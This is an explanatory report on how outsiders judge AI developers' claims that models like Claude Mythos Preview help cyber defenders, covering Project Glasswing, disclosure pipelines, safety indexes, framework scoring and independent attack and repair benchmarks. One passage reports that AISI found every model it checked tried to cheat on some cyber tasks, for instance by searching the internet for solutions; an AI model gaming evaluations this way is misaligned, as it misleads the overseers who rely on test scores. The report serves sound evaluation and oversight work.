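# How outsiders have judged AI developers' claims to help defenders

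## What do developers claim about defence, and who judges it?

A defensive-benefit claim is an AI developer's statement that one of its models, or the way it manages access to that model, makes people or systems safer. Developers have used such claims to justify building powerful models, releasing them, and sometimes withholding them. The best-documented examples concern software security, because a model that reads code well can also find mistakes in it.

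Some of those mistakes are vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to crash a machine, steal data or take control. An exploit is a working method of doing this. Each piece of software has a maintainer, the person or team responsible for it, who fixes a vulnerability by changing the code and publishing the change as a patch. A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainer does not yet know about. Much important software is open source, which means that anyone may read and reuse the code, and its maintainers are often unpaid volunteers.

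In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, had not explicitly trained its new model to attack software. They wrote that the ability came with general progress in coding and reasoning, which made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

### The Glasswing launch

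That model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, along with a programme for using it, Project Glasswing, but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found "thousands" of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

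Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for running the model. It also donated $4 million to open-source organisations: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, including whatever it could disclose about the vulnerabilities fixed. A first update followed on 22 May.

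Anthropic argued that restricting the model would give the owners of important software time to find and repair its flaws. It expected that other developers would soon have similar models, and that some of these would reach people with no interest in using them safely.

### Three claims in one announcement

The announcement described Glasswing as a step toward giving defenders "a durable advantage". Three separate claims sit inside that phrase:

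- the model finds flaws that matter;
- the flaws get fixed;
- defenders gain more than attackers.

To show that a model finds flaws that matter, someone has to check a fair sample of its findings and assess how much damage an attacker could do with each. A bug's age is a poor guide to that damage. One of the announcement's three showcase examples was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The find is impressive, but Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine that accepted a network connection. The model did something considerably more serious in the Linux kernel, where it chained several flaws together to go from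 an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine.

At launch, the evidence for the thousands of findings that Anthropic could not yet describe was a review in which hired experts checked 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security the same month, Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out that the model's false-alarm rate was missing. That rate cannot be worked out from agreement on severity, because the model had screened its own findings before any human saw them. False alarms are less of a concern for bugs that make a program read or write memory it should not touch, because an automatic checker can confirm these errors. Carlini and colleagues had met no false positives in FFmpeg for that reason.

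In April, the claim that the flaws would be fixed was still mostly a forecast. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the time that careful checking and reporting take. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), quoted Nicholas Carlini saying in a launch video that maintainers had deployed patches, so that anyone running the software was "no longer vulnerable". Willison found the OpenBSD fix, dated 25 March, in code that was indeed 27 years old. But OpenBSD's notice only announced a source code patch, so a server remains vulnerable to the crash until its administrator applies it.

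The claim that defenders gain more than attackers is the largest of the three, and Anthropic's own researchers put it more cautiously than the announcement did. Carlini and colleagues compared language models with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The researchers expected the same of language models "eventually", but wrote that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers are careless about releases. A count of flaws cannot confirm or refute the claim that defenders gain more, because that also depends on what attackers do.

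### From a candidate finding to an installed fix

Several parties handle a finding before it protects anyone. In Anthropic's set-up, many copies of the model work in parallel, each starting from a different file of the same program, in a container cut off from the internet. A copy reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a bug report if the test succeeds. The result is a candidate finding, a possible vulnerability that nobody has checked. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate broadly, as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that the model produced.

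The next step is triage, which checks whether a candidate is real and how serious it is. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce each problem, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic's "true positive rate" is the share of reviewed findings that the firms judge real. This share includes duplicates of known bugs and "won't fix" cases, where the bug exists but the maintainer is unlikely to repair it, for instance because the affected code is hard to reach. Some findings go to the maintainer without triage, sometimes because the maintainer asked for this.

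The report is private at first to give the maintainer time to act. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the maintainer has had 90 days before the company may publish. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, the target falls to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Under the policy, Anthropic also seeks agreement on a sustainable pace before it sends one project a large batch of reports. The reason is that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, as Anthropic wrote in the first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026).

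If the maintainer accepts the report and writes a fix, the flaw is "patched upstream", meaning the official version of the software no longer contains it. A public advisory often follows, such as an entry in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities. Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some release a fix without any notice. A flaw may also receive its CVE number before a patch exists.

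Once a patch is released, people still have to install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explained that security teams often test an update first in case it crashes their systems, that many fixes require downtime, and that most cyberattacks target known vulnerabilities that companies have not yet patched. Publishing a fix can even raise the danger for a while. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, described a patch as a roadmap to the bug, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview build working exploits by itself, given only a CVE number and a pointer to the code change. Anthropic's policy is therefore generally to wait another 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

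Each stage depends on different people with different limits on their time, so a count at one stage is a poor guide to the next. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard showed 37,966 candidates, 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 patches. Anthropic attributes the gap between candidates and reports to the queue for human review, though the totals alone could also mean that most candidates are worthless. Reviewers give priority to the findings that look most severe, so their verdicts may not hold for the remaining candidates. A missing patch may mean that the maintainer is busy, disagrees with the report, or fixed the problem without Anthropic noticing. None of these totals shows how many machines run the repaired version.

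### Baseline and net effect

Even a complete record of installed fixes would not show how much the model contributed. That depends on what defenders would have found or fixed without it, using older models, ordinary tools or human experts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer announces that its model found 100 flaws in hospital software. Maintainers fix 50 of them, but they would have found and fixed 40 of those in the same year anyway. The baseline is 40, and the model accounts for 10 additional fixes. Hospitals install these, which prevents 12 break-ins. Meanwhile, attackers who get a copy of the model, or study the patches it led to, carry out 5 break-ins that they could not have managed otherwise. The net effect is the gain to defenders minus the gain to attackers, both measured against what would have happened without the model. Here that is 12 − 5 = 7 fewer break-ins.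 If the attackers had managed 20 instead of 5, there would have been 8 more break-ins than without the model, and the developer's announcement of 100 flaws would still have been true.

Real baselines are much harder to establish. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with a great deal of new money for bug-hunting. Epoch AI noted that earlier models might have found the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. A comparison with last year therefore can't show what an older model would have found this year with the same budget.

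The right baseline also depends on which decision is in dispute. The decision to build Mythos Preview has to be compared with not building it, and the decision to restrict access with a general release or a different choice of partners. Anthropic's forecast about its rivals complicates both comparisons. If attackers were going to get an equally capable model within months, Mythos Preview adds less to their abilities, but Glasswing then gives defenders mainly a head start. The value of that head start depends on how many fixes people install before the rival models arrive.

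### Who does the judging

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, an article for the German site KIberblick, noted that outsiders can measure only the open-source side of the programme, because flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products do not appear in the public record. Quartz (2026) reported that partners had to keep findings inside the programme until Anthropic relaxed the rule in May.

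Anthropic publishes a ledger of cryptographic hashes for the open-source findings. Each hash is a short fingerprint computed from the description of a flaw. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company has not changed the text since publishing the hash, but a match does not show that the flaw is real or serious.

The people who judge developers' claims work from very different material. Safety indexes grade whole companies. In the best known, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts relied largely on public material and a questionnaire, which four of the companies did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

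Government testers can run the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute gets access to leading models before release and has them attack simulated computer networks. When it tested Mythos Preview, the networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

Other assessors come from the security industry. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, tracks Glasswing through CVE records and Anthropic's ledger, and reported its findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The triage firms and the maintainers are among the few who see individual bug reports while those reports are private.

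| Assessor | What it can see | What it cannot see | How it is funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety index (Future of Life Institute) | Published policies, research and news; companies' survey answers | Internal records; answers that companies decline to give | Mainly a private endowment |
| Government tester (UK AI Security Institute) | The model at work, often before release | Performance against live defenders; what happens to reported flaws | £66 million a year of public money |
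| Triage firms | The findings that Anthropic sends them, in full | Candidates still in the queue | Contracts with Anthropic |
| Vulnerability tracker (VulnCheck) | CVE records; the public ledger | Partners' private fixes; details still under embargo | Sales to customers |
| Maintainers | Reports about their own software, and the work these cause | Reports to other projects | Often unpaid; some get donations or wages |
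| Independent practitioners and journalists | Public statements and patches; what insiders tell them | Usually the restricted model and its raw output | Other jobs, readers, sponsors, advertising |

Money links some of these groups. The Future of Life Institute takes no money from AI companies or governments and is funded largely by a 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, but its *Finances* also records early grant money from Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now graded in the index. An OpenAI vice-president confirmed in the British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that the company supports the UK institute's Alignment Project, a research programme on keeping AI systems controllable. Anthropic's $4 million went to organisations that support the maintainers who receive its bug reports.

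## Do safety indexes and watchdogs grade defensive benefits?

The best-known safety index, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, doesn't grade defensive benefits. It measures how carefully companies handle the dangers of their own models. Anthropic ranked first in the Index with an overall grade of C+, but that result isn't evidence for or against its claims about Project Glasswing.

### How the Index works

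The July 2026 edition is the fourth; the Future of Life Institute published the first in November 2024. It covers nine companies, which are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute's staff sorted the 37 indicators into six domains and gathered facts about each company. They stopped gathering evidence on 3 June, so it could include the launch of Glasswing and Anthropic's first update on it, but nothing later.

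The seven experts then graded whole domains rather than single indicators, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. Not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains into an overall score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no score per indicator, so outsiders can't tell how much any one indicator affected a result.

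| Domain | Indicators | What they cover | Closest item to a defensive-benefit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and how hard testers push the model; human uplift trials; independent review; outside testing; bug bounties | Cybersecurity tests, which measure skill at attacking |
| Current Harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks; protection against fine-tuning; watermarks; privacy; incidents; military use | None |
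| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How a company's published policy identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | None |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very advanced AI; internal monitoring; safety research; support for outside researchers | A line about cyber-defence roadmaps |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection of whistleblowers | None |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Technical disclosure; voluntary codes; incident reports; statements on extreme risk; lobbying | Reports on stopping misuse |

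The bug-bounty indicator covers rewards for people who find ways to make an AI model misbehave, such as prompts that get round its safety training, and not mainly rewards for finding ordinary software bugs. In the "Military Use of AI" indicator, defence means armed forces. The institute added only two indicators for this edition, that one and one on safety incidents. Both fall under Current Harms, so the institute added no indicator to record protection in the year of Mythos.

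The Future of Life Institute's line about cyber defence appears in its notes on existential safety strategy. It wants companies to have detailed roadmaps toward defences that could withstand terrorists or well-funded states before critically dangerous systems exist. It isn't clear whether these are the company's own defences or everyone's. None of the nine company entries under that indicator describes such a roadmap. A reviewer who knew of one could only have counted it as a small part of a much broader judgment about controlling advanced AI.

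### How Mythos appears in it

In the Index's introduction, the Future of Life Institute presents Mythos as evidence that AI capabilities have become dangerous. Citing Carlini and colleagues, it repeats the claim that the model found thousands of flaws, and adds that the model wrote working exploits without human guidance, with the cheapest runs costing under $50. The passage doesn't mention Glasswing or the repair of any flaw.

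The Index's figure of "thousands" comes from Anthropic, so the Index is not a second source for it. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Mythos comes up again in the material on existential safety that the reviewers received. There, the institute's staff wrote that Anthropic had arguably become the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, partly because it had the strongest model. The staff therefore treated the model as a reason for concern, while Anthropic presents it as a benefit to defenders. Both descriptions could be accurate, but Anthropic's entry gave the reviewers only the staff's concern.

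The Risk Assessment sheets cover a different Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, which is available to the public. During training, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities. For cybersecurity, the sheets list hacking puzzles, attacks on simulated company networks, and attempts to turn Firefox crashes into exploits. They include no count of repaired flaws and no measure of help to defenders. Meta's entry includes a check on whether its model tends to write insecure code, which is closer to measuring defensive benefits but tests for accidental harm.

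The Future of Life Institute treats the same benchmark differently for two companies. CyberGym gives a model 1,507 tasks in which it must reproduce known vulnerabilities. The institute lists it among Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities. In Z.ai's row, the institute describes CyberGym as a test of finding vulnerabilities in real open-source software and comments that the company's published score of 43.2% is "not related to risk assessment". This is probably because Z.ai reported the score as an achievement and drew no conclusion about danger from it. The benchmark tests the same skill in both cases, and Glasswing depends on that skill too.

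The grading scale for this domain makes it hard to get credit for that skill. The institute's guidance to reviewers requires "no serious harm potential" for an A, while a B allows serious harms if the company controls them well. Taken literally, this rules out an A for any company whose model is excellent at finding flaws, however many defenders use it, because attackers could use the same ability.

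Biology gets similar treatment. One benchmark in the Current Harms domain records how often a model refuses hazardous, expert-level questions about viruses. The institute notes that this expertise is also useful for beneficial research, but it grades only the risk, since only refusals improve the score. That is reasonable for this benchmark because experts had selected questions that a model ought to refuse.

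### Findings that bear on defensive claims

Some of the panel's criticisms also apply to defensive claims, though the reviewers were writing about danger. The most useful is about human uplift trials, which compare a group that has a model with a group that does not, to measure how much the model improves people's performance on a task. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the flagship models it assessed. Anthropic had run two biology trials on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and Panoplia Laboratories had run one, also in biology, that included an earlier Google model.

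The indicator covers only trials of people's ability to cause harm, but the same design would supply the baseline that defensive claims lack. An experimenter could give the model to one group of maintainers, give a second group the same budget but only its usual tools, and compare how many serious flaws each group fixes. Companies get no credit for running such a trial under any indicator.

The panel also found almost no independent review of safety evaluations. The institute means a review in which outside experts check whether a developer ran its own tests properly and interpreted the results fairly. The grading sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. Several companies do let outsiders test their models, but those testers produce new results and need not check the developer's.

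Some of those testers are paid by the company whose model they test, and the panel treated this as a limit on their independence. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Google DeepMind also pays assessors and gave a similar assurance. Both companies have the final say over what their published model reports include about the findings.

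Payment alone is a weak reason to dismiss a test, because somebody has to pay for skilled testing. Control over publication matters more. Illinois's SB 315 makes a similar distinction. Starting in 2028, large developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year. They may pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the outcome, and they must publish at least a redacted copy of the report. The auditor will check whether the company has met its safety framework obligations, not whether its products help anyone. For Glasswing, the comparable question is what Anthropic's triage firms could publish if they disagreed with the company.

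The panel's comments about "safety-washing" are easy to misapply to defensive claims. They refer to companies that define risk narrowly and then market their product as safer than the alternatives, when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. None of the panelists was discussing bug-finding. Elsewhere in the Index, the Future of Life Institute uses the word for mistaking a gain in capability for progress in safety, which fits defensive claims much better. A model that finds more vulnerabilities than its predecessor is more capable, but that does not by itself make anyone safer.

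The institute found that reassuring statements about safety from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It doesn't name Anthropic in this finding, and a company's lobbying record is poor evidence about whether its bug counts are accurate. An inflated defensive claim could in principle lower a company's grade for Information Sharing, since the guidance reserves an F for companies that withhold or distort safety information. But no indicator directs reviewers to look for such claims.

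OpenAI comes closest to getting credit for protecting outsiders. The Future of Life Institute lists the company's regular reports on disrupting malicious uses of its models as a progress highlight. On its grading sheet, the institute lists nine of these reports, from February 2024 to February 2026, and notes that they describe attackers' tactics and count the accounts OpenAI banned. It also lists three such reports from Anthropic and one from Google.

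These reports can help other defenders recognise an attack, and a ban may stop one. But they mostly concern the attackers' side of the net effect, specifically denying attackers help from OpenAI's own product. A banned user may move to another model, so the number of bans doesn't show how many attacks were prevented. The credit is also for transparency, so OpenAI earns it by publishing the reports, whether or not the bans reduced crime.

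### Scoring the companies' own safety policies

A safety framework describes the severe dangers a company will test for and what the company will do if it finds them. If developers had to weigh benefits against risks by any fixed method, their frameworks would probably describe it. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has scored these frameworks in the most detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

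The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. They published their reasons and the passages they relied on for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. The Index publishes nothing this detailed about its grades.

Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, at 24%. Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

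These grades assess only developers' documents. In its framework, xAI promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests. A developer may also do more than it writes down. The researchers scored whether a commitment exists without judging its quality.

One of their complaints is that companies often require safeguards once a model gives a malicious user "meaningful uplift", without defining that term. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds. If a developer doesn't say how much help to attackers is too much, nobody can work out how much help to defenders would make up for it.

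Ten of the 12 developers also scored 10% or less for monitoring changes in risk outside the company, such as what attackers have become able to do. They track little beyond what their own models can do. Such a developer can report how many flaws its model found, but it can't tell from its own monitoring whether attackers gained more over the same period.

A company may well accept more risk if it expects more benefit, so the criteria on risk tolerance are the natural place to ask for evidence of benefits. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had stated a maximum acceptable risk, with a severity and a probability, and found that none had. Meta received 10% for hoping that its framework would encourage research on measuring "risks and benefits". The researchers also checked whether companies had sought outside guidance on their risk tolerance and whether they had justified departures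 from industry norms. Almost all scored zero on both. None of these checks requires a company to prove a benefit that it uses to justify a risk.

The frameworks do use baselines, but for risks rather than benefits. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival had already developed similar capabilities without equivalent protection, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI had a comparable clause. The researchers object that such clauses tie safety standards to what competitors do instead of to the absolute level of danger.

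The reasoning is sound provided a developer applies it to both risks and benefits, since a rival's similar model reduces both the danger and the protection that the developer's own model adds. A developer is using two different baselines if it discounts its contribution to risk because rivals have similar models, but counts every flaw its model finds as a benefit.

### Other trackers

Most other watchdog projects were last updated too early to judge Glasswing. The Future of Life Institute's list of related work gives 15 September 2025 as the last update of AI Lab Watch, in which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman evaluated what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks. His other project, AISafetyClaims.org, was last updated on 1 September 2025, seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the contents of safety frameworks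 in 2025, but Stelling and colleagues class that comparison as descriptive, meaning that METR gave no scores.

Only SaferAI's public ratings were updated after April 2026, and they rank safety frameworks. They are also not fully independent of the Index, because the Future of Life Institute took the Index's four safety framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though the Institute's own reviewers did the grading.

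None of these projects scores companies on their defensive claims. Their assessments of risk also differ. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues say the difference arises because their scores depend only on the companies' frameworks, and Meta's framework contains firmer commitments than its other work would suggest. A grade for defensive benefits would be at least as sensitive to choices about what to count.

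### Should a safety grade count benefits?

There is a good case for leaving defensive benefits out of safety grades. A safety grade is supposed to measure how well a company controls the dangers it creates, and fixing a flaw in a web browser does not stop a model from helping an attacker. Averaging the two would hide this difference. If the Index added a seventh domain for defensive benefits and reviewers gave Anthropic an A in it, the company's overall score would rise from 2.66 to (6 × 2.66 + 4.0) ÷ 7 = 2.85, and its grade from C+ to B−, without any improvement in its safeguards.

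Developers can also easily inflate benefits, because they run the model, choose the software and decide which number to announce. Anthropic, for example, could accurately announce either the number of candidate vulnerabilities on its dashboard or the far smaller number of patches. Graders who rely on public documents have little evidence with which to check that choice. Rewarding large numbers would also encourage companies to send maintainers more reports, whether or not the maintainers could handle them.

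Developers weigh benefits as well as risks in their own reasoning, so watchdogs that grade only the risks leave half of the argument unexamined and the developer's account of the benefits unchallenged. This is especially awkward when access is restricted. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public as a safety measure, and it bases its defensive claim on having given the model to selected organisations. If danger is the only measure, the best number of partners is always zero, so nobody can judge whether Anthropic chose the right number without also considering the benefits.

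Drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its side effects, but they expect controlled trials before they accept that the benefits are real. Safety indexes could borrow that standard by grading the evidence for a defensive claim instead of the size of the benefit, and by reporting this grade separately from the safety grade. The Index already has similar indicators for harm, which record whether a company ran an uplift trial or brought in independent reviewers. Indicators for defence could record whether the developer stated a baseline, let outsiders check a random sample of findings, and tracked fixes until they were installed. A company with modest, well-documented results would then score higher than one claiming a large benefit that nobody can check.

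This seems better than ignoring benefits or adding them to the total. Graders could do most of it from public documents, because they would only need to establish that the evidence exists. Checking whether the evidence is right requires testing the models.

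## What have independent tests measured?

Most independent tests have measured how well AI models attack. These tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to it within a month. Tests of defensive work, such as repairing a flaw or investigating a break-in, are fewer, and their results are mixed. The trials that compare people working with and without a model are small or out of date.

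### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of cyber test. One is a suite of about 95 short tasks, in which a model must obtain a hidden string of characters by breaking into a program or working out how it works. AISI sorts the tasks by the security experience a person would need, which is more than ten years for the hardest group. No model could complete those expert tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

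The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network containing a series of vulnerabilities. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to part of the network and must complete 32 steps to take over the rest. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

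In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the Cooling Tower range and did not finish, so that failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so someone using more tokens could probably get better results.

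GPT-5.5 arrived later the same month and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it scored 71.4% on the expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) added that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

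Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Two identical models, each with a 25% chance of finishing each attempt, would get different scores in about 80% of such comparisons. Earlier in the month, AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73% on the expert tasks, so a three-point gap between models means little. The results still support calling the models comparable, which casts doubt on how long a head start Glasswing could provide.

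AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, covered a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Anthropic had improved Mythos Preview without renaming it, so any score for the model needs a date. The short tasks had also become too easy. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the short tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

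In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released models had by then finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 finished it once. It averaged 17 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download it, and users can strip the safeguards from a model they run themselves. The testers ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer might get less from those models than the scores suggest.

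AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, estimated that the leading downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. AISI described this gap as time for defenders to prepare. But it based the estimate on comparisons with closed models released before Mythos Preview, and cautioned that it could not predict how soon downloadable models would repeat the jump that closed models then made. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* noted that on AISI's chart two newer closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed The Last Ones. That range may soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

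All these scores come from undefended networks, and The Last Ones was deliberately built with a route to the end, which a real network may not have. A high score therefore shows what a model can do to a weakly defended network that an attacker has already entered, but not how much a defender would gain from using the same model. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and live incident response, but it had announced no results from them on its blog by late October.

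The consulting firm Booz Allen included a defended network in its Cyber Weapon Index, which scored nine American and nine Chinese models. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reported that only Claude Mythos gained full control of the network. This is some evidence that the strongest models can be dangerous even to defended networks, but the index measures how well models attack rather than how well they help defenders.

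Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, for example by searching the internet for the solution. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model checked tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. AISI reads the transcripts behind its published scores by hand and believes undetected cheating has not raised those scores.

### XBOW's test of Mythos Preview

XBOW sells automated penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that help customers find and repair weak points in their own systems. Its test of Mythos Preview is therefore more relevant to defenders, although the model still acts as the attacker. Anthropic invited XBOW to try the model before launch, and ten of the company's experts took part. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reported their results in May.

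XBOW's benchmark uses open-source web applications with known flaws. The company restores the vulnerable version and gives a model up to 80 actions, such as running a script, to find the flaw and demonstrate it on the working site. A model gets no credit for only describing a suspicious line of code. For every 100 flaws that Opus 4.6 missed, Mythos Preview missed 58. When both models could also read the source code, Mythos Preview missed 45 for every 100 that Opus 4.6 missed.

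Ziegler called the model "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less impressive at proving that a flaw is exploitable. It performed worse without access to the live site than without the source code, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. This is a limitation for Project Glasswing, which relies heavily on reading code. XBOW has a commercial interest in the finding because its product gives models access to live sites.

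SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* summarised this result by saying the model did "not so well against the source code alone". A reader could take that to mean the model was poor at reading code, but Ziegler found the opposite. The weak result came from asking the model to build a working exploit for a site it could not interact with.

The model tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings, but also rejected some genuine ones because the evidence did not meet its criteria exactly. XBOW separately asked models whether particular scripts were safe to run on a customer's site. Mythos Preview answered correctly in 77.8% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 81.2%. The much smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1%, but XBOW had tuned the instructions for that model. These mistakes matter to defenders because they have to keep a site running while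 they test it.

Finding known flaws one at a time is only part of a defender's job. Ciccone (2026), also writing for XBOW, argued in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* that a defender has to understand everything that is exposed, because an attacker needs only one way in. XBOW's benchmark doesn't measure how much a model leaves undiscovered in an application.

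### Can models repair the flaws?

An attack is fairly simple to score, because the model either reached its target or didn't, but a repair is harder. A patch may block the one attack the tester tries and leave the program open to another, or it may stop the attack by breaking something users need.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on both attack and defence, using 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Organisations had paid between $10 and $30,485 for reports of these flaws. A model had to find a flaw without hints, exploit a flaw that the researchers described to it, or patch one. A patch passed if the program still worked and the researchers' own exploit failed.

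The best model of the time found only 12.5% of the flaws. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of them and exploited 47.5% when it ran in Codex, the company's coding tool. Anthropic's Claude Code also patched more flaws than it exploited, by a similar margin. That gap largely disappeared when the researchers ran comparable models in their own simpler software, where they patched 35–60% of the flaws and exploited 37.5–67.5%. The coding tools are built for editing programs, which probably explains much of the defensive advantage.

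A larger test with newer models had less reassuring results. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems on attacking and repairing the same 209 publicly known memory flaws. An attack passed if it reproduced the observable signs of the original exploit, and a repair passed if the patched program built and those signs disappeared.

| Test | Model and software | Attack success | Repair success |
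|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 40 flaws | o3 in Codex | 47.5% | 90% |
| | o4-mini in Codex | 32.5% | 90% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Heldt and colleagues, 209 flaws | GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 77% | 84% |
| | GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 96% | 85% |
| | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 80% | 57% |

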